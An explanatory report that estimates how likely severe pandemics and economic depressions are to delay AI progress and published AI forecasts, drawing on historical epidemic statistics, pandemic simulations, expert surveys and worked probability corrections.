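# Pandemics and economic depressions as threats to continued AI development

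## What AI development depends on and what would count as derailing it

A severe pandemic or an economic depression could delay the development of artificial intelligence (AI). The likelihood and length of such a delay matter to anyone who relies on a forecast of AI progress, because these forecasts usually name a date, and a disaster can make that date wrong even if the forecaster understood the technology well.

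*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an essay entered in a contest held by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, is the best-documented attempt to quantify the risks from both pandemics and depressions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, while "transformative AGI" means AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied ten probabilities to reach their estimate, including the probability that pandemics would not delay transformative AGI beyond 2043 and the probability that depressions would not.

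### What AI progress runs on

AI developers need money, chips, data centers with the power to run them, researchers, and paying customers. Money comes first because it buys most of the rest. Most of AI companies' spending goes to compute, the computing power they use to train, test and run their models, according to *Data Insights*, a series from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023.

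Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list five ways in which a pandemic could slow all this down. It could throw the world into recession or depression, reduce investment in chip factories, tangle chip supply chains through lockdowns, border closures and staff shortages, kill key researchers, and make the remaining ones less productive. For a depression they mention only its chilling effect on research and investment. Spread over the five inputs, the likely effects look roughly like this:

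| Input | How a severe pandemic would reach it | How a deep slump would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The pandemic sets off a slump, and investors hold back | Profits fall, and lenders and shareholders pull back |
| Chips | Lockdowns, closed borders and sick staff hold up factories and shipments | Orders fall, and chipmakers postpone new factories |
| Data centers and power | Building sites and equipment makers run short of workers | Owners cancel or postpone sites they have not yet paid for |
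| Researchers | Some die or fall ill, and others get less done | Laboratories stop hiring or lay people off |
| Paying customers | Customers lose income, though some may want more software for remote work | Firms and households cut what they spend on AI |

Nearly everything in the slump column results from a lack of money. A pandemic directly affects people and goods and may then cause a slump, so a severe one could do both kinds of damage at once.

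Discussions of AI progress usually pay too little attention to customers. *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Gartner that data center owners would have to take in a total of $8.5 trillion by 2030 for their spending to pay off, while businesses and consumers will probably bring them at most $3.6 trillion. If that is roughly right, the current pace of building already depends on customers who have yet to appear, and a slump would delay them.

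### The scale in 2026

Capital spending is money companies spend on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power plants. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX planned up to $828 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Amazon planned $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, up to $88 billion. These totals cover all of the companies' long-lived assets, so the part that goes to AI is somewhat smaller. The four companies other than SpaceX were on course to spend more than $720 billion, nearly three times their level of two years earlier, according to Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*.

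The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about sixfold, according to Epoch AI. Growth has therefore already slowed without a pandemic or recession causing it.

The largest AI data center by power in November 2026 was the Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Its capacity was about 1,037 megawatts, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts the city of San Diego draws on average. Epoch AI's power figures for data centers are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and about 80% of the time they fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. SpaceX's Colossus 2, estimated at 946 megawatts, may therefore be larger than New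 Carlisle. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028 if Microsoft finishes it as planned.

Few companies make these decisions. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A shock that changed these five companies' plans would change most of the build-out. But a funding cut would first slow the arrival of new chips, and researchers could go on using the chips the companies already own.

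### Three outcomes that people call derailment

A shock can delay a milestone past its forecast date. It can pause progress temporarily, as would happen if the large companies stopped building for two years and then resumed where they left off. Or it can stop progress for decades. People use the word "derail" for all three, though their consequences differ greatly.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mostly use "derail" to mean missing a date. In this sense, a shock derails transformative AGI if it delays the milestone past 2043, even if work never stops. A few years of slower growth would be enough. This is a modest meaning of the word, but it makes it easy to check whether a derailment has happened.

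Suppose an AI milestone would arrive in mid-2029 without any shock, but a pandemic in 2027 delays it by three years, to mid-2032. That delay would make a forecast of arrival by the end of 2030 wrong, while a forecast of arrival by 2100 would still be correct.

Whether a delay derails a forecast depends on the forecast's slack, the time between the date the milestone would otherwise have arrived and the date the forecaster named. In the example, the 2030 forecast has a year and a half of slack, so a one-year delay would not have made it wrong, but a two-year delay would have. The pandemic would not have derailed the forecast if it had struck in 2030, after the milestone, or if the milestone had been due only in 2031, since the forecast would then have been wrong anyway. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that a shock counts only if it comes well before transformative AGI, and they advise readers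 who expect transformative AGI within five or ten years to reduce the derailment figures substantially.

For 2043, the same essay puts the chance of derailment at 10% for pandemics and 5% for depressions. For 2100 it lowers these to 5% and 2%, even though the longer period leaves room for many more disasters. The stated reason is that a war, pandemic or depression could halt AGI development for decades and still leave enough time before 2100, so only a lasting inability to build AGI, or a lasting loss of interest in it, would matter by then. The 2043 figures are therefore mainly about missed dates and the 2100 figures about something close to a permanent stop, so the lower figures don't imply that delays will become rarer.

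Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest that the mild American recession of 1969 may have delayed interplanetary travel by decades, because it affected how Congress budgeted for the successors to the Apollo moon program. They raise this as a possibility and do not argue it at length, but it illustrates how even a mild recession can cause a long delay by ending a program that has a single funder.

### Recession, depression and severe pandemic

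The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER)'s *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. An NBER committee keeps the standard list of American recessions. It weighs depth, spread and duration together, and an extreme reading on one can make up for a weak reading on another, so it classified the collapse of early 2020 as a recession though it lasted only two months, from February to April. The committee does not follow the rule often used in newspapers, two consecutive quarters of falling output, which the recession of 2001 would not have met.

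The 2020 recession is still the latest on the list in NBER's *Business Cycle Dating*. The AI investment boom that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022 has therefore never been through an official American recession, and nobody has direct evidence of how it would behave in one. (The committee has announced past peaks between four and twelve months after the event, so a very recent downturn might not appear yet.)

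NBER does not date depressions, and economists use the word loosely. Some mean only the period of decline, but more of them also include the time until activity returns to normal. A numerical threshold works better for counting depressions. Barro and Ursúa (2008), in *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, counted every cumulative fall of at least 10% in output or consumption per person, from the peak before the crisis to its lowest point. In later work they called such falls depressions. The threshold separates ordinary recessions from depressions by a wide margin. American output per person fell by 3% in the 1982 recession, as Barro points out, and by 29% between 1929 and 1933, according to NBER's *Macroeconomic Crises Since 1870*.

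The number of economic disasters counted depends heavily on the threshold. Barro earlier found 60 disasters in 35 countries using a threshold of 15%. He and Ursúa later found 152 falls in output in 36 countries using a threshold of 10% and better data. Any quoted probability of "depression" therefore needs a stated threshold.

The 10% line also fits AI imperfectly, because output per person measures how badly off a country is and is a poor guide to any single industry. A fall in technology shares could cut off money for data centers while the wider economy shrank by only 2%, and a government could keep paying for AI research through a slump that met every definition of a depression.

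Pandemics are usually graded by the share of humanity they kill. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use the 1918 influenza, which killed about 1% of the world's people, as their benchmark for a severe pandemic. At today's population, that would be roughly 80 million deaths. They estimate that COVID-19 killed about a tenth of that share, and they put "mild" in quotation marks when describing it because it still killed millions and disrupted chip supply chains for years. Some expert surveys include a separate question about pandemics that would kill a billion people or more. Thresholds in survey questions range from a million deaths to human extinction, and a probability given for one threshold cannot be used for another.

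A pandemic's death toll is only a rough guide to how much it would harm AI development. Factories and building sites are slowed by lockdowns, absent workers and closed borders, and governments impose lockdowns and close borders partly according to how frightening a disease seems at the time. A pandemic that killed well under 1% of people could delay chip production for longer than a deadlier one that passed quickly.

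A pandemic and a depression can also be part of the same event. In 2009, as swine flu spread during a deep recession, Barro warned that a pandemic could turn a severe recession into a depression (Marketplace, 2009). He had in mind the influenza of 1918 to 1920. In *Stock-Market Crashes and Depressions*, Barro and Ursúa list an American depression in 1917–21 and think the influenza likely drove it. Adding the probability of a pandemic to the probability of a depression would count such a case twice.

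### From a yearly chance to a chance over several years

Estimates of rare disasters often come as an annual probability, the chance that the event happens in any one year. A forecast covers several years, so the annual figure needs converting. If the annual probability is p, the chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − p. The chance of getting through n years in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. The chance that the event happens at least once is whatever remains:

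**1 − (1 − p)^n**

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start from about 1% a year for a pandemic like that of 1918 and 0.5% a year for a depression. Over twenty years, and over the three years that a forecast made now for the end of 2029 would cover, those rates give:

| Annual probability | Over 3 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0% | 18.2% |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 9.5% |

Simple multiplication gives nearly the same answers for short periods (3 × 1% = 3%) but overshoots for long ones (20 × 1% = 20%), because it counts a period with two disasters twice. The formula can also convert the chance over a long period into an annual chance, which makes forecasts that cover different periods comparable. For example, a survey estimate of a 10% chance of some disaster over fifty years implies about 0.2% a year.

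The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year and that each year's outcome is independent of the others, neither of which is quite true. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call constant risk a simplification that is "doubtless wrong, but hopefully not too wrong". If the risk changes, the total risk is one minus the product of each year's chance of escape. Ten years at 1% followed by ten years at 2% give a total risk of 26%, well above the 18.2% in the table for twenty years at 1%. The risk has much less time to change over three years, so nearly all of the uncertainty in a near-term estimate comes from the starting figure.

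These are all chances that a shock occurs. The chance of derailment is lower, because the shock must also come before the milestone and delay it past the forecast's deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a depression at about 10%, but assumed that half of depressions would not delay transformative AGI past 2043, which reduced the chance of derailment to 5%.

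## Which published AI forecasts already allow for pandemics and slumps

Some AI forecasts assume that no disaster will happen, so their figures need lowering to allow for derailment. Others have already moved their dates back to allow for disasters, and lowering those figures again would count the same risk twice. Often only a clause in a survey question or a footnote shows which kind a forecast is.

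### Surveys that ask experts to assume no disruption

Müller and Bostrom's survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), told respondents to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". It asked them when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The survey went to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013, including conference participants and the 100 most cited authors in AI, and 170 replied. The median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

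Grace, Stewart and colleagues used the same words when they surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Their definition was stricter, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 10% chance of this by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all of the questions repeated those of 2016 and 2022, so the condition probably applies to those rounds too. The 2023 round seems to be the latest, since the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026) still relies on it.

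The instruction does not define "major". A respondent thinking of nuclear war would still have allowed for recessions, and perhaps a repeat of COVID-19, while one thinking of COVID-19 would have excluded such a pandemic. The instruction also refers to scientific activity, which could continue in most of the world's laboratories even if a slump halved spending on data centers. It is probably safest to assume that respondents excluded a pandemic like that of 1918, and perhaps a depression, but not an ordinary recession.

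Small changes in the wording of a survey question can affect which disruptions the forecasts allow for. According to Müller and Bostrom, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom polled 35 people at a 2011 conference and asked for dates "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". A depression might slow progress for years without halting it, so those respondents had reason to allow for one in their answers. Their median date for a 50% chance was 2050.

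Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents a very similar question without the instruction. It concerned "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2116, 69 years later than for high-level machine intelligence. Grace and colleagues think it conceivable that the gap arose because respondents expected major disruption to science. They also point out that these respondents had first considered when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons and other specific workers, which may have made them more cautious.

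Expected disasters can hardly explain most of the gap between the forecasts for full automation and high-level machine intelligence. Respondents gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037. For high-level machine intelligence, the chance by 2037 must lie between 10% (the figure for 2027) and 50% (the figure for 2047). Suppose it was 30%. Disasters could lower that to 10% only if respondents saw a two-in-three chance of a disaster by 2037 and expected any such disaster to rule out full automation by then. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start from annual rates of 1% for a severe pandemic and 0.5% for a depression, which give about a 19% chance of at least one between 2023 and 2037.

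Other features of the wording clearly had large effects. When Grace and colleagues asked by what year there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, the answer was 17 years away. When they named years and asked for probabilities, the 50% point was 34 years away. Correcting for pandemics and slumps is worthwhile, but the 2047 forecast would still be imprecise.

### The changing conditions of the AI Futures Project

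The AI Futures Project is the research group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. Its forecasters have twice changed the conditions stated in their forecasts since April 2025.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the timing estimate published with the scenario, estimates when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Its models assume "no large-scale catastrophes happen (e.g., a solar flare, a pandemic, nuclear war)". They also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down and that supply chains are not significantly disrupted.

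The models don't allow for recessions either, although that list doesn't mention them. One of the two comes closest to doing so by assuming that compute growth slows by half from 2029 because companies can no longer raise their investment as quickly. Compute still grows under that assumption, but in a slump investment could fall. Anyone using the model dates therefore still has to allow for both pandemics and slumps.

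Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) replaced the list with a general rule in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. From then on, their forecasts would be "conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible". They admitted that they had been unclear about this before. Their supplementary materials had implied that they adjusted for non-technical slowdowns, while some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed the opposite. They gave government intervention as an example of what they now leave out. Taken literally, the rule also leaves out pandemics and slumps, because a company that has lost its funding or its chip deliveries is no longer going as fast as the technology allows.

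These forecasts still include ordinary limits on money. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which introduced the underlying model, gives a significant chance that growth will slow as companies reach limits on investment, chip production, recruitment and energy. A reader who adjusts the forecasts for a slump should therefore count only a sudden fall in funding, because they already allow for a gradual leveling off.

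These forecasters call their final figures "all-things-considered", but that doesn't necessarily mean the figures allow for disasters. Halstead's version of the August model gave a 70% chance that by January 2030 a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. He lowered this to 60% in his final forecast because the model seemed overconfident. His specific worries were mostly technical, such as whether AI systems would be reliable and well aligned enough to work alone.

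Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) stated a narrower condition in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10. They forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". A company with such an AI would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The condition excludes only slowdowns that somebody chooses, such as an industry-wide pause or an international agreement, both of which the forecasters recommend. Nobody chooses a pandemic or a slump, so both remain possible under this wording, whereas the August rule excludes them.

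The ambiguity makes little difference over so short a period. At Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's annual rates, the chance of a severe pandemic or a depression between mid-November 2026 and the end of 2027 is about 1.7%. If "likely" means 60%, and every such shock kept the superhuman researcher from arriving in 2027, the forecast would fall only to 59%. For a stronger milestone, AI that can automate all white-collar work, the same forecasters give a 35–65% chance before 2028, a range 30 points wide.

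### Forecasts that include disasters by judgment

Alongside their models, Lifland and Jurkovic published a forecast in April 2025 that considered "other possible influences such as geopolitics and macroeconomics". Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch also contributed. The table gives their median dates for a superhuman coder. The task-length model extends the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, and the gaps model adds up the time AI would need to get from solving a set of test problems to doing real work inside an AI company.

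| Forecaster | Task-length model | Gaps model | All things considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch | – | 2032 | 2033 |

The final dates are one to three years later than the model dates. The forecasters can have added at most that much for pandemics and slumps, because the delay also covers government action, war and errors in the models, and they published no breakdown. The final forecasts also blend the two models, so the difference between columns is not purely an allowance for outside events. For example, the late end of Jurkovic's 80% range was 2044 in the gaps model and 2040 in his final forecast. An allowance for disasters would have made it later, but he also gave weight to the task-length model, where it was 2033.

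The forecasters' stated reasons suggest that pandemics and slumps account for little of the shift. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027 Not So Fast*, Schwarz gives FutureSearch's main reasons: governments might intervene more, China might invade Taiwan, and AI companies might stumble or put other products first. Neither a pandemic nor a recession is among them. (He describes the shift as about one year, but the medians he reports, January 2032 and November 2033, are 22 months apart.) FutureSearch's *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025) adds that government intervention might be the most important consideration.

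Lifland wrote in December 2025 that he had lengthened his earlier forecast because of "unknown unknowns", and that he was glad he had. He then moved the new model's median for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because the model might be wrong and training data might run short. A serious slump could be one of the unknown unknowns, but nothing suggests that he estimated its probability separately.

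Forecasts on open platforms include disasters implicitly. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit a forecast, people predict when somebody will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. The median answer was 2055 in January 2022 and 2033 in June 2025, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). Forecasters are not asked to assume that all goes well, so anyone who thinks a pandemic might delay general AI should already have given a later date.

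It is unclear whether Metaculus forecasters do allow for disasters. Their median moved by 22 years in about three and a half years, and an allowance of a few months would be impossible to detect in a change of that size. Even so, the wording of the question gives readers no reason to adjust a Metaculus date for disasters. Someone who suspects that the forecasters neglect pandemics can reasonably argue for a later date, but that is a disagreement with them about the risk. The same applies to the survey forecast of full automation by 2116, which also carried no condition.

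Allyn-Feuer and Sanders avoid this guesswork by giving pandemics and depressions separate factors in their calculation. Anyone who thinks their figure for pandemics is too high can replace it and multiply again. Readers can also remove both shocks by dividing the final result for 2043 by 0.90 for pandemics and by 0.95 for depressions. This raises the result by about 17%, so a 1% chance of transformative AGI would become about 1.2%.

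### Converting a forecast that assumes no shock

To turn a conditional forecast into an overall one, a reader needs two more numbers: the chance of a shock within the forecast period, and the chance of reaching the milestone on time despite it. The overall chance is the average of the two cases, weighted by how likely each is:

**P(by date) = P(by date, if no shock) × P(no shock) + P(by date, if shock) × P(shock)**

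Suppose an AI milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by some date if there is no shock and a 30% chance if there is one. The chance of a shock is 10%. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 900 have no shock, and the milestone arrives by that date in 540 of them. The other 100 have a shock, and the milestone arrives by that date in 30 of them. The overall chance is therefore 570 out of 1,000, or 57%.

A quicker way to get the same answer is to multiply the chance of a shock by how much it would lower the chance of reaching the milestone. Here a shock has a 10% chance of happening and would lower the milestone's chance from 60% to 30%, so it lowers the overall forecast by 3 percentage points. Even a shock that made the milestone impossible by the date would lower the forecast by only 6 points. So when a shock is unlikely, a reader can be quite wrong about its effect and still get the overall chance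 nearly right.

This example has the same structure as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's treatment of depressions, which turned a 10% chance of a depression into a 5% chance of derailment. Multiplying 60% by 0.95 also gives 57%. This shortcut uses the chance that a shock happens and causes the milestone to miss its date, whereas the formula uses the chance that a shock happens. Someone who put 5% into the formula as the chance of a shock would allow twice for the possibility that the milestone survives a shock, and would get 58.5%.

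Readers can also go wrong by leaving shocks out altogether or by subtracting them from a forecast that already includes them. The table shows both errors for the 60% forecast, with a shock that halves the chance of success:

| Treatment of shocks | 10% chance of a shock | 30% chance of a shock |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 60% | 60% |
| Counted once (correct) | 57% | 51% |
| Counted twice | 54% | 43% |

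Both errors are small when a shock is unlikely and grow with its probability, so they matter much more for forecasts that run to the 2040s than for those that end in 2027. A forecast can also allow for one kind of shock and leave out another. For example, a survey respondent might have assumed there would be no severe pandemic but allowed for recessions, in which case a reader should subtract only for pandemics.

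Many forecasters publish a median date instead of a probability, and the same correction makes that date later. The survey gives a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. If there is again a 10% chance of a shock that halves the chance of success, the overall chance by 2047 falls to 47.5%. For the overall chance to be 50%, the chance without a shock has to be about 52.6%. The survey forecast rises by about 2 percentage points a year on average between 2027 and 2047. If that rate continued, the median would be a little over a year later, in 2048.

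The same shock moves the median date less when the forecast is spread over fewer years. If the cumulative probability rose by 20 percentage points a year, as it might for a milestone that nearly everyone expected within a few years, the median would move by less than two months.

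## How likely a severe pandemic is

Correcting a forecast for pandemics requires the annual probability of a severe one. The usual first estimate is the base rate, which is how often such an event has happened in the past. Since 1900, only the 1918 influenza has killed at least 1% of humanity. One event in 127 years is about 0.8% a year, close to the 1% that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume.

A single event in 127 years is very weak evidence, though. It is compatible with any true rate between about 0.04% and 3.7% a year (a 90% confidence interval). Researchers can improve on this estimate by using the many smaller epidemics in the historical record to work out how rare the largest ones should be, or by simulating epidemics that have never happened.

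### Four centuries of epidemics

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) compiled a list of 476 epidemics since 1600 and studied the sizes of the 395 that occurred by 1945. They excluded later epidemics because vaccines and treatments ended many of them, and they wanted to know how diseases behave when medicine doesn't stop them. They also excluded epidemics that were still under way, including HIV/AIDS, malaria and COVID-19. Deaths and duration are known for 182 of the 395. Another 108 killed fewer than 10,000 people each, and only the dates and duration are known for the remaining 105.

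They then gave each epidemic an intensity:

**intensity = deaths ÷ (world population × duration in years)**

The 1918 influenza killed about 32 million people over three years, or 5.7 per thousand people per year. According to official counts, COVID-19 killed about 3.5 million people in its first 72 weeks, or 0.33 per thousand per year. The annual death rate from the 1918 influenza was therefore about 17 times as high.

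Next, they fitted a curve to the intensities. It gives the chance H that an epidemic, once it has started, reaches an intensity of at least i:

**H(i) = 0.38 × (1 + 1.40 × (i − 0.001) ÷ 0.0113)^(−0.71)**

The 0.38 is the share of epidemics above a minimum intensity of 0.001, below which the curve does not apply. The exponent matters most for large epidemics, and because it is so small, their probability falls slowly as intensity rises. An epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare. By this formula, about one epidemic in 38 reaches the intensity of COVID-19 and about one in 280 reaches that of 1918. The hundreds of smaller epidemics thus help estimate the frequency of an event that has happened only once in modern times.

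To get an annual probability, Marani and colleagues also needed the number of new epidemics per year, which varied ninefold over the period. They counted epidemics in blocks of twenty years and assumed that only this number changed, while the curve stayed the same. For the present they used 2000–2019, when the published figures imply about one new epidemic every three years. The results were:

| Event | Average interval | Annual probability |
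|---|---|---|
| COVID-19's intensity or worse, at the 2000–2019 rate | 129 years | 0.8% |
| 1918's intensity or worse, at the 2000–2019 rate | 877 years | 0.11% |
| 1918's intensity or worse, at the rate around 1918 | 181 years | 0.55% |
| 1918's intensity or worse, if new epidemics became three times as frequent as now | 292 years | 0.34% |

Since 1600, the annual probability of an epidemic like that of 1918 has ranged from 0.11% to 0.89%, so the choice of years alone can change the estimate eightfold. Errors in the historical death counts affect it much less. When Marani and colleagues randomly varied each epidemic's intensity by up to 50%, the estimated present recurrence interval stayed between 730 and 1,081 years.

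The present figure is at the bottom of the historical range, which is a slight reason to doubt it. Marani and colleagues cite evidence that new diseases emerged more and more often between 1940 and 2000, and they think the present rate could plausibly triple in the coming decades.

Marani and colleagues' COVID-19 figure also mixes pre-1945 epidemics that mostly ran their course with a pandemic in which lockdowns and contact tracing reduced deaths. They cite modeling that suggests deaths in some countries could have been eight times higher without such measures. An epidemic of that intensity should occur only once in 523 years.

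### The correction and the 2% figure

Many people still quote much higher probabilities from the same paper. Marani and colleagues originally estimated that an epidemic like COVID-19 would occur every 59 years on average, and one like that of 1918 every 400 years. *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, published by the journal in March 2023, cut the probabilities by more than half. Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought* still gives the old figure of a 2% annual chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. Even the corrected paper's summary box still gives the old 38% chance of experiencing such a pandemic in one's lifetime, although the main text now gives 17%.

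Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also use an annual risk of about 2% for a pandemic like COVID-19, but they miscalculate the risk over twenty years. Their table gives a 66.8% chance of such a pandemic, which is actually the chance of having none (0.98²⁰). The chance of at least one is 33%. A 66.8% chance would require an annual risk of about 5.4%. Their 18.2% chance of a pandemic like that of 1918 is calculated correctly.

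The choice of annual rate matters even more than the error. At the corrected rates from Marani and colleagues, a pandemic like COVID-19 has about a 14% chance of occurring over twenty years, and one like the 1918 flu has about a 2% chance.

### A simulation of 100,000 years

*Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, 2023), a working paper from the Center for Global Development, argues that the historical record is a small sample of what could happen. When a few rare events cause most of the deaths, a short record will often miss the worst of them and make the risk look too low.

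Madhav and colleagues' computer model starts outbreaks of influenza and new coronaviruses at historical rates. For each outbreak, it randomly draws values for how easily the disease spreads, how deadly it is, and how soon governments respond. It then simulates the disease's spread around the world, using data on travel and on how well prepared each country is. They ran 100,000 simulated versions of "next year". They estimated the annual probability of a given death toll as the share of simulated years in which the outbreaks that began that year killed at least that many people.

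| Deaths worldwide | Annual probability |
|---|---|
| 1 million or more | 6.3% |
| 10 million or more | 4.2% |
| More than 80 million (about 1% of humanity) | 0.8% |
| 100 million or more | 0.6% |

Madhav and colleagues put the annual chance of a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 at 2–3%, counting only deaths that authorities would report. COVID-19 had 6.5 million reported deaths by the end of 2022. The table gives a higher chance, 4.2%, for 10 million deaths because it includes unreported ones. Madhav and colleagues think COVID-19 directly killed 11 to 12 million people in 2020 and 2021 alone. Counting all direct deaths, their model's annual chance of another pandemic that bad is about 4%.

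An appendix table in the same paper gives the annual probability of a pandemic like that of 1918 as below 0.001%, and the ten-year probability as below 1%. These figures are inconsistent, since 0.001% a year is only 0.01% over ten years. The annual figure was probably meant to be 0.001, or 0.1%. The table also compares estimates of all deaths in 1918 with simulated reported deaths, so the 0.8% figure is a better guide to pandemics that kill 1% of humanity.

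### Why the two estimates differ

The simulation puts the annual probability of a severe pandemic at 0.8%, about seven times the historical curve's 0.11%. Part of the gap comes from different definitions of "severe". By the death toll that Marani and colleagues use, the 1918 influenza killed about 1.7% of humanity, which would be nearly 140 million people today. In the simulation, a pandemic that kills 110 million people has an annual probability of 0.5%, and one that kills 150 million has 0.3%. So for events of the same size, the simulation's probability is only about three times the historical curve's. The gap is also about threefold for a pandemic like COVID-19.

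The remaining difference probably has several causes. Madhav and colleagues simulate respiratory viruses in a world of crowded cities and air travel, while Marani and colleagues fit their curve to all kinds of epidemics before 1945, including plague. The historical method also relies on the low number of epidemics recorded since 2000, and the simulation on dozens of assumptions, such as that influenza pandemics come between 5 and 135 years apart.

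The last century offers a rough check on the two estimates. Adjusted for population growth, the death tolls of the 1957 and 1968 influenza pandemics were each roughly 2 to 4 million by Madhav and colleagues' count, well below that of COVID-19. If the annual chance of a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 had been 2–3%, the chance of having none from 1921 to 2019 would have been only 5–14%. At 0.8% a year, it would have been 46%. But this period starts just after the 1918 influenza pandemic and ends just before COVID-19. If both are counted, there have been two such pandemics since 1900, or 1.6% a year, which lies between the two estimates.

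*When models and reality clash* (2024), a review by the University of Leeds project REPPARE, criticizes the simulation and its results in more detail and argues that it overstates the years of life that would be lost. Outsiders cannot fully check the simulation because part of its code and data belongs to Ginkgo Bioworks, where most of its developers work. Marani and colleagues, by contrast, have published their data and code.

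Madhav and colleagues, however, regard their estimates as a lower bound. The estimates leave out laboratory accidents, deliberate attacks and diseases that scientists do not yet know. They also assume a constant risk, though the researchers think it is rising as people travel more and come into closer contact with wild animals. The confidence intervals in both papers are much too narrow to cover these uncertainties, because those in the simulation reflect only the random choice of simulated years, and those in the historical study reflect only errors in the recorded intensities.

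### Pandemics that people cause

There is almost no base rate for pandemics that start with a laboratory accident or an attack. The most obvious candidate is COVID-19, but *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety* (Tabarrok, 2026) calls a laboratory origin "plausible, though unproven". If COVID-19 did start with a laboratory accident, then accidents have already caused one of the two worst respiratory pandemics since 1900. With so little data, researchers have to ask people for their estimates, a method called elicitation.

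The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting world events. Both groups thought biological threats were less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. To avoid spreading dangerous information, the institute kept some questions out of the main tournament and asked about engineered and natural pathogens in a separate survey. The tournament took place before ChatGPT's release, and its questions about catastrophe and extinction do not give an annual rate for pandemics that kill 1% of humanity.

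The institute asked for an annual rate in 2025, though for a much smaller event. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also estimated how the chance would change if large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, acquired certain abilities. The experts' medians were:

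| Assumption | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and screening of synthetic DNA orders | 0.4% |

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The experts' answers, taken literally, therefore imply a risk of 1.5%, five times their starting figure.

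A newer survey by the institute suggests this would be too high. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to forecast the results of a trial by the nonprofit Active Site. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks over eight weeks, some with the internet alone and others with AI models as well. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference small enough to be chance.

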